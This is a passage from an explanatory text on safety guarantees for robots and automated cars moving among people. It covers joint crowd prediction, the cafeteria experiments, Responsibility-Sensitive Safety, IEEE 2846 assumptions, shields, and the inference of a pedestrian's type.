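The paths in step 1 stay the same whatever the robot does. If the three people would close ranks when a robot approaches, a forecast that they will stay evenly spaced is wrong once it does. A "perfect prediction" would therefore have to be response-dependent, stating what the people would do for each robot plan. Trautman and Krause's claim is best read as a criticism of the independence assumption, because more accurate measurements of people's movements cannot show how they would respond to a robot.

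### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman considers two ways to bring the response in. One is to predict the crowd's paths given the robot's path, p(crowd | robot's path, observations). He warns that if this model assumes that everyone gives way, the planner will behave as though it controlled the crowd, and the robot will be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He prefers a *joint prediction*, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's paths at once:

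p(robot, crowd | observations) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(robot | observations) · Πᵢ p(personᵢ | observations)

The factors on the right, apart from ψ and the constant Z, are independent predictions. Each is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. The *interaction potential* ψ makes joint forecasts less probable if they bring anyone too close together. For each pair at each moment, it contributes a factor

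1 − α · exp(−d²/(2h²))

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α sets its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths coincide and 0.87 when they are 2h apart. The planner finds the most probable set of paths, carries out the first step of the robot's path and repeats the calculation with new observations.

Suppose the robot and the person in the earlier head-on corridor meeting are each equally likely to take either side, and the two sides are 2h apart. If their choices are predicted independently, the chance that they pick the same side is 50 per cent. Multiplying by ψ and rescaling reduces it to about 1 per cent, so the robot can keep going. The reduction comes entirely from the assumed α and h, and nobody has observed whether this person is paying attention. If the person hasn't noticed the robot, the true chance may still be 50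 per cent.

Trautman answers that as an unyielding person comes closer, the evidence of their movement outweighs the initial assumption of cooperation, and the planner steers around them. This works if the evidence arrives while the robot can still stop or turn, which depends on distances and braking ability that ψ does not include. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) describes a planner that underestimates cooperation as overcautious and one that overestimates it as overaggressive.

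### The cafeteria experiments

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested joint prediction in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology during lunch. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, in an area of 20 m². Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planner received the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision. Over about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and collected data on 488.

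The study compared five ways of controlling the robot. One planner predicted each person's movement independently. Two predicted people's movements jointly, one using a single known goal for each person and the other using several possible goals, such as the food counters. A reactive planner drove the robot straight ahead at the fastest speed, up to 0.3 m/s, that seemed safe for the next half-second, the time the robot needed to stop. In the fifth method, human operators drove the robot by remote control.

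An operator walked near the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. A run was "unsafe" if it ended in such an emergency stop, so the rates below measure emergency stops rather than physical contact.

| Planner | Unsafe runs | Share | Share at equal crowd densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prediction | 80 of 126 | 63% | 63% |
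| Joint prediction, one goal | 25 of 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint prediction, several goals | 21 of 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues conclude from the raw shares that the planner with independent prediction was unsafe more than three times as often as the best joint planner. But the independent planner faced dense crowds more often. About 46 per cent of its runs took place at roughly 0.55 people per square metre or more, compared with 19 per cent of the best joint planner's runs. The last column corrects for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the independent planner's mix of densities. The joint planner's advantage then falls to a factor of two, which is still substantial. The densest crowds add a lot of uncertainty, since the best joint planner made only five runs above 0.8 people per square metre, all of them unsafe.

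The planner with independent prediction often failed because it found no way through the crowd and crept along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. The reactive planner, which also treated people as moving obstacles, needed no emergency stops, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped making progress and waited for the crowd to thin. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that robots need a model of cooperation to get through a crowd than that they need one to be safe, because a slow robot with good brakes was safe without one.

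Cooperation also depended on people noticing the robot. Customers hardly noticed the first version, a low platform with a laptop and a camera, especially when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The team then gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A model fitted to people's behaviour around the second version would have been wrong about the first, even if both ran the same software.

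These results no longer show what robots can do. Later systems often learned to move through crowds by trial and error. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), for example, Fan, Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network to turn laser scans, the robot's speed and its goal directly into a velocity command. Such a network can learn cooperative behaviour without an explicit forecast, but the designer then has no written assumption about people to check.

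### Does the environment's rule change?

Lo, Alkoby and Stone, in *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, make a more basic objection to treating people as environment. A Markov decision process requires a fixed rule P(s′ | s, u) for how the state s changes under an action u. In the planners they criticise, s describes only the robot, and people appear as places that the robot can't enter. These places change as people walk, so a move that is safe now may cause a collision two seconds later, even though s and u are the same. A plan based on the old rule is then no longer valid. Replanning at every step keeps the plan up to date, but it can produce erratic paths that people find hard to interpret.

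Lo and colleagues replace the decision process with a *stochastic game*. In this model, several agents act at the same time, and the next state depends on all their actions. The state now includes everyone's situation, and the rule s′ = f(s, u, h) is fixed again. If people choose their actions by a known policy π, the value of a state to the robot is

V(s) = max_u E[ r(s, u, h) + V(f(s, u, h)) ], with h drawn from π(s)

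where r is the immediate reward and E is the average over people's actions.

A simpler repair would be to add people's positions to the state of the ordinary decision process. This is enough for the problem as Lo and colleagues state it, provided that the state also includes whatever else determines how people move, such as their speed. The designer can then use the known policy π to average over h, as in the first section, and get a fixed rule P(s′ | s, u). The equation above is then the standard equation for a single decision-maker. In the corridor, a rule based only on the robot's position changes as the person walks, but a rule that also includes the gap and the person's speed can stay the same.

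The repair fails when two people in the same recorded state behave differently for reasons the state leaves out, such as when one has seen the robot and the other is reading a phone. Adding variables to the state can help only if the robot can observe or infer them. Calling the model a game does not solve this, because the modeller still has to specify or estimate π.

A game becomes necessary when people's policy depends on the robot's policy. For example, drivers may notice that a car always yields and change how they drive around it. The fitted rule P(s′ | s, u) can then go out of date whenever the designer changes the robot's behaviour, so the designer has to work out both policies together. Lo and colleagues' equation does not do this, because it takes people's policy as given. Their argument therefore supports including people in the state, but it supports using a game mainly where people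 adapt to the robot.

### Planning through influence

Drivers respond to one another constantly, and Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a planner that makes use of this. It chooses the car's actions u by solving one optimisation inside another:

u* = argmax_u R_R(s, u, h*(s, u))

h*(s, u) = argmax_h R_H(s, u, h)

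R_R is the car's reward, and R_H is an estimate of what the human driver wants, such as making progress and avoiding a crash. For each plan u, the inner problem finds the driver's best response h*. The outer problem then picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward, given that response. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) explains the simplifying assumption that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and doesn't try to influence it. This avoids an endless regress of each side reasoning about the other.

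Because of this, the car can merge in front of a driver and count on the driver to brake, whereas a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. In other cases, Sadigh and colleagues' car blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. These manoeuvres emerged from the optimisation without anyone programming them as signals, and a user study suggested that they do change what human drivers do. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the car's reward this way can implicitly manipulate the driver.

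Removing the influence can make a car worse at overtaking. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a short-range planner that assumes, at each step of its calculation, that a small change in the car's plan won't change the driver's. The car became less aggressive in simulation, but when it had to overtake a driver in the same lane, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. The same planner performed better when the designers combined it with a longer-range game.

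The nested optimisation also gives the modelled driver more information than real drivers have. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that the car plans first and the modelled driver knows its plan. On a road, both act at once, and the driver has to guess what the car will do from what it has done so far.

### When the response does not come

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, grant that treating drivers as moving obstacles is "physically safe", though defensive and hard for others to read. That is true only if the predicted regions are wide enough, as the 2.7 m case shows. Planning through influence gives up this safety. If the driver does not brake, the car is in a position it entered only because it expected them to.

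Suppose merging ahead is worth 10 to the car if the driver brakes and −100 if they don't, because the two then collide. Merging behind is worth 4. If the driver fails to brake with probability q, merging ahead has an expected value of 10 − 110q, which exceeds 4 when q is below about 5.5 per cent. A planner that assumes the best response sets q to zero and merges ahead every time. One that estimates q correctly still merges ahead when one driver in twenty fails to brake. If a collision is worth −10,000 instead of −100, the threshold drops to about 0.06 per cent, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

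Suppose the person in the corridor walks at 0.8 m/s and the planner expects them to step aside when the gap reaches 2 m. The robot drives at full speed until then and starts to react only when the person keeps walking. It needed a gap of 2.7 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the person at about 0.86 m/s. A guarantee that assumes the person steps aside by 2 m does not protect someone who is looking the other way.

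In Christie and Losey's 2025 simulations, wrong forecasts generally led to more collisions. Models learned from crowds may make such errors because, as Lo and colleagues point out, designers usually fit them to people walking among other people, who may behave differently around a robot. When Lo and colleagues put a robot in a public space, some people kept well clear of it because they couldn't predict what it would do. Others refused to yield, and some of them complained that the robot should have waited.

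One reply is to add a *courtesy term*, which makes the robot count the inconvenience it causes other people as its own loss. Lo and colleagues' planner weighs the robot's own progress against the pedestrian's. It behaves aggressively when most of the weight is on the robot, and always waits for the pedestrian to pass when most of it is on the pedestrian. In the merging example, if the driver loses 8 by braking and the car counts this as its own loss, merging ahead is worth only 2 and the car merges behind. If the driver loses only 3, merging ahead is worth 7 and the car still relies on the driver to brake. Courtesy makes the robot depend on people's responses less often, but it does nothing for safety when the robot still depends on them.

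Another reply addresses those occasions directly. Lo and colleagues let the planner use its forecast of people's behaviour for most of an encounter, and assume the worst only in the last period before a possible collision, which they call the final period T:

maximise E[ r₀ + … + r_{T−1} ] + min_h Q(s_T, u_T, h)

The first part is the average reward under the forecast. Q is the value of the final period, including a large penalty for a collision. The minimum covers everything people might do in that period. In the full worst-case game of the previous section, the minimum applies at every step.

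Assuming the worst case only at critical moments need not weaken the guarantee. The filter in the previous section already works this way. With people walking at up to 1.6 m/s, the corridor robot can expect the person to step aside as long as the gap is more than 3.9 m. At 3.9 m, it must brake unless the person has already stepped aside.

The check must cover a long enough period. If it covered only the next second, the corridor robot would react at 3.1 m and hit an approaching person at about 0.6 m/s. Lo and colleagues' planner uses one-second periods, which suit their simulated robot because it can slow from its travelling speed of 0.7 m/s to 0.3 m/s in that time. They count contact at 0.3 m/s or less as safe because, they argue, people easily avoid such a slow object.

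Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, tested a later version of the planner with three types of simulated pedestrian, based on behaviour they had seen in public. *Reciprocal* pedestrians cooperate, *cautious* ones prepare for the worst and *aggressive* ones expect the robot to yield. The planner always assumed that pedestrians were reciprocal. In 100 trials with one pedestrian, there were no collisions with any type, but wrong forecasts delayed the robot. It had to slow to its safety speed in 21 per cent of encounters with reciprocal pedestrians and 74 per cent of encounters with aggressive ones.

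In 20 harder trials with three pedestrians of mixed types, the team compared the planner with two alternatives. One used worst-case assumptions throughout. The other relied on the reciprocal forecast and checked the worst case only while carrying out each move.

| Planner | Trials in which the first plan included slowing down | Trials in which the robot slowed down | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
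| Worst case throughout | 100% | 100% | 4.95 s |
| Forecast, with a check during execution | 30% | 100% | 3.35 s |
| Forecast, with worst-case checks in the plan | 85% | 100% | 3.22 s |

None of the three led to a collision, whereas the forecast without any check led to one in 70 per cent of trials. Checking at critical moments therefore preserved safety in these simulations and cut the delay by 35 per cent compared with assuming the worst throughout. Including the checks in the plan changed the delay by only 0.13 s, which is well within the variation between trials. However, it reduced unplanned slow-downs from 70 per cent of trials to 15 per cent, which should make the robot's movements easier for people to follow.

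After twenty trials without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the case for safety has to rest on the worst-case check. The check covers changes of up to 0.7 m/s in each pedestrian's speed within a period. Someone who breaks into a run may exceed that, and Lo and colleagues say their guarantee depends on having the right set of human actions, which only tests with real people can establish. They also exclude people who deliberately keep blocking the robot. Their game ends once the paths no longer conflict, so it does not cover a person who lets the robot pass and then steps in front of it again.

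## Guarantees that assume people behave reasonably

Lo and colleagues' worst-case check leaves out people who deliberately keep blocking the robot. Designers of automated cars often leave out much more. They assume that other road users may do anything except violate a stated norm, for example by cutting in without leaving room or failing to brake for a car slowing down ahead.

The norm removes some actions from the action bound, and the same worst-case methods as before apply to the actions that remain. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes research that computes the areas other road users could reach but leaves out any behaviour that would make them solely responsible for a crash.

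A safety guarantee can exclude a human action either because people don't take it or because they shouldn't. A limit of 1.6 m/s on walking speed is a claim about what people do, so one faster walker refutes it, whereas a rule against running in the corridor is about what people ought to do and isn't refuted by people running. Wide agreement on a norm is therefore weak evidence of how often people follow it.

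### The duty of care as a formula

The best-known model of this kind is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot prevent a collision if its neighbours steer into it, and that it could avoid such situations only by staying off the road. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

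Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why they want a proof rather than a safety record. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If society expects machines to be a thousand times safer, a manufacturer would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, to demonstrate this, and would have to repeat them after every change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one version of the software may not capture how human drivers react to the next.

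RSS expresses in formulas the legal *duty of care*, the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It has five informal rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, give way even to someone who wrongly takes priority, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

For the first rule, the rear car must keep far enough back to stop in time. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula adds up the worst behaviour that the model permits:

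1. The front car brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the model allows it, and travels v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops.
2. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time. It covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes at b_r, the least braking that the model requires of it, and covers another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r).

The gap must make up the difference between the two cars' distances:

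d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. It is enough to compare the cars' positions at the start and when both have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of those two times. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so after their speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap only shrinks.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_r = 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m while it responds, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 55.1 m to stop, a total of 65.4 m. The gap it needs depends on the braking assumed of the front car:

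| Hardest braking by the front car | Front car's stopping distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 15.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 45.4 m |
| Instant stop | 0 m | 65.4 m |

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make a *proper response*, which means braking at b_r or harder, after at most ρ seconds, until the gap is safe again. An induction like the one for safety filters then proves that the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the result as a contract in which each car must follow the rules and may rely on the others to do the same. If every car followed them, there would be no collisions.

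Hasuo excludes some physically possible events from the contract, such as a comet that brings the front car to a sudden halt. A more ordinary example is a front car that runs into a stationary lorry. A rear car that had kept the 40.4 m gap could then hit the wreck at 14 m/s without breaking any rule.

The fifth rule gives some protection when others break the contract. Suppose the rear car is 15.4 m behind the front car, which brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4. If the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car after 2.2 s with a closing speed of 11.7 m/s. If it also brakes at 8 m/s² after its response time, it stops 2.6 m short. But the formal version of the rule permits evasive braking only up to b_f, the limit that the car behind relies on. If b_f is 4 m/s², the rule does not permit the 8 m/s² braking that would prevent this crash.

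### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

RSS does not fix the value of b_f or of its other parameters. The engineering body IEEE addressed such assumptions in a standard, IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. Slides that IEEE (2022) released that January define *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition concerns how often people do something, whether or not they should. Drunk driving has a measurable rate, so it can be reasonably foreseeable even though driving norms forbid it. The standard's scenarios also include pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore the right of way.

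For each scenario, the standard lists quantities that a safety model must limit. Some limits are ceilings on what other road users do. For example, a car that follows another must assume some maximum braking by the vehicle in front. Other limits are floors, which set a minimum standard for how others respond. A car with someone behind it assumes that the follower will respond within a maximum time and brake at no less than a minimum rate. A driver who has fallen asleep may stay below every ceiling but will not meet this floor. Any guarantee that uses a floor therefore depends on other people noticing the machine and reacting to it.

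The slides give the limits as symbols, without numbers. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), gives guidance on choosing values, updating them as a situation develops and validating them. IEEE's working group lists an amendment to the main standard, 2846a-2025, as pending publication, and IEEE's catalogue describes it as an approved draft. According to its scope, the main standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

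Engineers record such choices in the operational design domain, along with types of road, speeds and weather. The assumptions about people vary with these conditions, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would set different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. An entry for the corridor robot might be "hospital corridors, robot speed up to 1.5 m/s, adults walking at up to 1.6 m/s who stop within one second when the robot brakes".

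The robot can check the first two items itself and avoid operating outside them, but it has no such control over the people. A car that does not drive in snow may still share the road with a drunk driver, even if its domain specifies sober drivers.

### Relying on people to brake

RSS needs separate rules for each kind of traffic situation, and there are a great many. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, specify much less. The designer names one *backup action* for the robot, such as braking gently in a straight line, and a set of backup actions for the person, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering in any direction. A *shield*, which is a type of safety filter, then checks each action that the robot's planner proposes:

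1. It predicts the state that the action would lead to.
2. From there, it assumes that the robot takes its backup action at every step, and that the person takes any sequence of actions from the backup set.
3. It calculates a region that contains every state that could result. The region may be too large but never too small.
4. If the region contains no collision, and everyone in it is at rest after a fixed number of steps, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it takes its backup action.

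Inala and colleagues prove that the robot never collides with a person who meets three conditions. The person must put avoiding an accident above everything else. They must allow for the robot taking its backup action. They must also take one of their own backup actions whenever they no longer have a plan that is safe against everything they expect the robot might do. As long as they still have a safe plan, they may do anything, so the robot does not need to model where the person is going or why.

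In the corridor, suppose the person's backup action is to stop within one second of the robot starting to react. They can still walk 1.6 m in that second, and the robot needs 1.5 m to stop, so the required gap is 3.1 m. This is 0.8 m less than the gap required for a person who may keep walking. If the person doesn't stop, the robot hits them at about 0.6 m/s.

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulated traffic, where a robot and a human had to merge, cross an intersection or pass each other during a left turn. They compared three controllers: an aggressive one that ignored people, the same controller with the shield added, and one that planned around people by assuming they would keep their current speed and direction.

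In 100 simulations with computer-controlled people, the shielded controller had no collisions and was only slightly slower than the aggressive one. The forecasting controller was much slower and had some collisions. The shielded controller's lack of collisions was to be expected, because the team had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as it could be without becoming unsafe around these same simulated people.

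In the harder test, 18 real people steered the human's car from a keyboard. They were told to put safety first but to try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded controller was again faster than the forecasting controller, but this time it was somewhat less safe. The paper nevertheless reports this experiment under a heading that says the method "ensures safety for real humans". The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only people who take a backup action in time. Inala and colleagues suggest more conservative settings, tuned to data from real drivers. Such settings would make the assumption true more often, but someone would still have to measure how often.

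### Asking for as little as possible

A designer can also look for the weakest demands on people that still let the robot do its job. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks in which a robot and a person take turns and neither knows the other's goal. Its software calculates which actions the person must never take, which they may take only a limited number of times, and which they must take now and then if they keep getting the opportunity. If the person meets these demands, the robot is certain to complete its task. The demands rule out no course of events in which the robot succeeds, so they are no stricter than necessary.

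At first the robot adapts silently, choosing at random among moves that could still work. It makes a request only when the person has violated the demands too often, but it always warns about actions the person must never take. In one demonstration, a robot arm and a person placed blocks on a grid of nine cells. The robot had to keep returning to arrangements with at least four filled cells and no two of them side by side, while the person wanted to fill a diagonal. Blocks in the four corners and the centre satisfy both goals, so the robot can let the person fill the diagonal. If the person keeps placing blocks that prevent every such arrangement, the robot uses a display to ask them to remove one.

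Gitelson and colleagues also ran a cooking game with a program in place of the human. When both players had the goal of making soup with three onions, the robot never needed to make a request. When one player's recipe called for three onions and the other's called for two, each got its recipe about half the time under the best setting. The experiment doesn't show whether real people would comply with the robot's requests.

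The robot is guaranteed to complete its task eventually, provided the person eventually does as asked. Requests are of little use in the last second before a collision, but the person learns from them what the robot is relying on. A driver behind an RSS car, by contrast, has no way of knowing what response time its designers assumed.

### Accidents that are not the robot's fault

Hasuo concludes from RSS that a vehicle that keeps to the rules is not legally responsible for an accident. This would help manufacturers, who currently can't tell how much liability they face. He also accepts that accidents will continue because other drivers may break the rules, so a proof that the vehicle was not at fault does not show that nobody was hurt.

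Suppose a small child runs down the corridor at 3 m/s and does not stop. A robot that relies on the backup action starts to react at 3.1 m and hits the child at 1.2 m/s. The child technically broke the norm, but nobody would blame a four-year-old for it. The designer had assumed adult judgement in a place where children might be. If the robot had been driving at half the speed, it would still have hit the child, but at only 0.2 m/s.

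A drunk driver who causes a crash is clearly to blame, but that does not reduce the harm. Suppose an automated car brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s², with another car 25 m behind it at the same speed. If the driver behind responds within one second and brakes equally hard, the second car stops at least 5 m behind the first. A drunk driver who brakes equally hard but takes two seconds to respond hits the automated car at a closing speed of 8 m/s, injuring its passengers even though the automated car was not at fault.

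RSS places the basic duty on the rear car, partly because this matches common sense and partly because it keeps the mathematics manageable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the front car also had to speed up when someone approached too fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same moment. To resolve such conflicts, the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different proof.

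A driver who never saw the robot is not always at fault, since the sun may have been low or the robot small and dark. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, an earlier version of their work, Inala and colleagues concede that real accidents contradict their assumption that people always act to avoid one, and give the example of a driver who does not see the other car. Designers have some influence over whether people notice a robot. Customers in Trautman and colleagues' cafeteria hardly noticed theirs until it had a torso and a hat. Making a robot harder to see would make such accidents more common, but the proof would remain valid.

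The earlier version also claimed that if the robot acted safely under the assumptions, the person would be at fault for any accident. The 2021 version drops this claim but keeps the name "safety modulo fault". It explains that "fault" refers only to the cases the guarantee excludes, and that the designer is responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy. This reading is better because whether an assumption is true is a separate question from who is to blame when it is false.

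### How much driving needs these assumptions

Defenders of RSS reply that nobody could drive without such assumptions. They are right about the car surrounded on a motorway, since no speed or distance can protect it if the drivers around it may do anything.

The reply is weaker for following distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that traffic could not flow normally if every driver left room for the car ahead to stop instantly. In the example above, with cars 5 m long, a lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour if drivers allowed for the car ahead braking at 8 m/s², and about 1,020 if they allowed for an instant stop. Losing a third of a road's capacity is serious, but a society could choose to accept that loss, at least on some roads. Each assumption therefore needs its own justification, beyond the fact that driving is impossible without any assumptions.

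Even if an assumption is necessary, engineers still need to know how often it fails. Suppose that once in 10,000 hours, other road users break the rules in a way the car can't compensate for, and that one in a thousand of these events kills somebody. That makes one death per 10 million hours, which is ten times better than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' figure for human drivers but a hundred times worse than their target, even though the car is never at fault. To find the real rate, engineers need the kind of statistics that RSS was supposed to make unnecessary. They can collect much of this data by observing ordinary traffic, and they don't need to start again after each software update unless people drive differently around the new version, for instance to exploit its caution.

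### Who sets the limits, and from what data

Manufacturers benefit from narrow assumptions, which allow shorter gaps and faster journeys and shift liability to others. Much of the added risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves argue that regulation should set the parameters, because they determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. IEEE's slides from the start of 2022 listed only two regulations that set any such parameters. One, a German rule, lets a car assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 45.4 m in the table above.

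IEEE's working group included carmakers, suppliers, mobility companies, universities and governments, but the slides list no organisation of pedestrians or cyclists. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes tuning RSS to what each society expects, as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". That could make a car's behaviour easier for local drivers to predict. But if drivers in some city habitually leave short gaps, a car that copied them would also have the accidents that short gaps cause.

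Measurements can inform the choice, and *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) sets out a method for deriving limits on speed and braking scenario by scenario. But data alone cannot determine where the limit should lie. The studies of pedestrians that IEEE's working group reviewed found very different speeds, depending on whom the researchers watched and where. Applied to the corridor, where the robot needs 1.5 m plus 1.5 s of the person's movement, they give these gaps:

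| Fastest pedestrian in the study | Speed | Gap needed in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, in a laboratory | 1.8 m/s | 4.2 m |
| Jogging, in a laboratory | 4.0 m/s | 7.5 m |
| Jaywalking at an intersection | 4.6 m/s | 8.4 m |
| Running, jaywalking at an intersection | 12.4 m/s | 20.1 m |

The last speed is about that of a world-class sprinter, and few people would insist on a 20 m gap in a hospital. But a regulator who chose 1.8 m/s because it was the highest speed measured among walkers would also be deciding that the robot need not be able to stop for anyone who runs.

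## Guarantees that depend on inferring a person's intentions

A fixed limit on how fast people are assumed to move has to cover everyone who might enter the corridor. A robot could instead watch the person in front of it and set a limit for that person alone. Suppose it concludes that someone is walking with a frame and will not exceed 0.5 m/s. The gap it needs falls from 3.9 m to 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 m, so it can keep moving where it would otherwise have to stop. The guarantee then holds only if the robot's conclusion is right.

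### Narrowing the bound by watching

In Hu's 2026 simulation of a road crossing, an automated car doesn't know whether the person ahead is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move forwards or backwards at up to 2 m/s, while a rider can reach 8 m/s but can only move forwards.

The car holds a probability b(θ) for each hypothesis θ about the person. Whenever it observes an action h, it updates that probability by Bayes' rule:

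new b(θ) = P(h | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(h | s, θ′) · b(θ′)

P(h | s, θ) is the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Hu uses a bell curve centred on the middle of each type's range, which is 0 m/s for the pedestrian and 4 m/s forwards for the rider. Suppose, for illustration, that both curves have a standard deviation of 2 m/s. A forward speed of 1 m/s is then 2.7 times as probable for a pedestrian as for a rider. If the car starts with even odds, the probability that the person is riding a Segway falls to 27 per cent after one such observation and 12 per cent after two.

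The filter's action bound contains every action available to any type whose probability is at least a set threshold. Hu sets this threshold at 0.2 for the choice between pedestrian and Segway. After the second observation, the Segway's probability is below 0.2, so the forward speed limit drops from 8 m/s to 2 m/s.

This step assumes that the person's next action is always possible for at least one type that the robot still considers probable enough to keep. Hu calls this the *inference hypothesis*. If the probability threshold is zero, the robot keeps every type and the filter becomes an ordinary worst-case filter.

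The inference hypothesis is a strong assumption, because past speed is evidence of what someone is doing and only weak evidence of what they could do. A Segway rider looking for a street sign may roll along at 1 m/s and then speed up. The update can also overstate the evidence if it treats successive speed readings as independent, because a person who is walking slowly now will usually still be walking slowly a tenth of a second later. Suppose that a robot measures someone's speed ten times in a second, and that each reading is 1.5 times as probable for a slow walker as for an ordinary one. If the robot treats the readings as independent, they multiply the odds that the person is a slow walker rather than an ordinary one by about 58.

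### Measuring confidence in the forecast

The idea that a robot should become more cautious when people surprise it goes back at least to confidence-aware prediction, which Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot, a small drone, assumes that people tend to choose actions that bring them efficiently to a goal:

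P(h | s) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, h))

Q scores how well an action serves the goal, and β sets how closely the person's predicted actions follow those scores. If a direct step scores one unit more than a detour, it is about 22,000 times as probable under the model when β = 10, but only 5 per cent more probable when β = 0.05. Economists and psychologists usually read β as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, even though the model fails to predict it.

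The drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten possible values of β. If the person leaves the expected path, low values of β become more probable, the predicted region spreads out and the drone keeps further away. It rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision is above 1 per cent.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to simulated drones. When the people walked around a spill missing from the drones' map, the drone that adapted its confidence β generally kept farther from them than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and arrived sooner. When the people headed for a goal that the drones didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone arrived several seconds sooner.

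The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues accept this optimistic approximation and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the drone, which was true of the people in the replayed recordings.

### Putting the belief into the game

A drone of this kind responds to its current confidence but does not plan for how that confidence will change. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, made the change part of the safety analysis, and Hu's 2026 filter uses their design. The state z now combines the physical state s with the robot's beliefs b. In the road crossing it has 18 numbers: seven for the positions and motion of the car and the person, two for the person's type and nine for the places they might be heading. The next state comes from a combined rule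 F, which moves the car and the person and also applies the Bayesian update. The Isaacs equation becomes

V(z) = min{ g(s), max_u min_h V(F(z, u, h)) }, with h limited to the bound inferred from z

By the usual induction, the car never enters the failure set if the inference hypothesis holds, the solution is exact, and the starting state has V(z) ≥ 0.

The car can drive less cautiously partly because ruling out a type makes the bound smaller, and partly because the car anticipates what it will learn. When the person's type is uncertain, an ordinary filter must allow for them moving backwards like a pedestrian now and speeding forwards like a Segway rider a second later. In the new game, moving backwards is strong evidence against a Segway, so the car can soon rule out that combination.

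The car can also act to get this evidence. In one simulated run, it turned left, and the person responded by moving in the direction that only a pedestrian can. The car could then rule out the person coming forwards faster than 2 m/s, so it turned right and passed in front of them.

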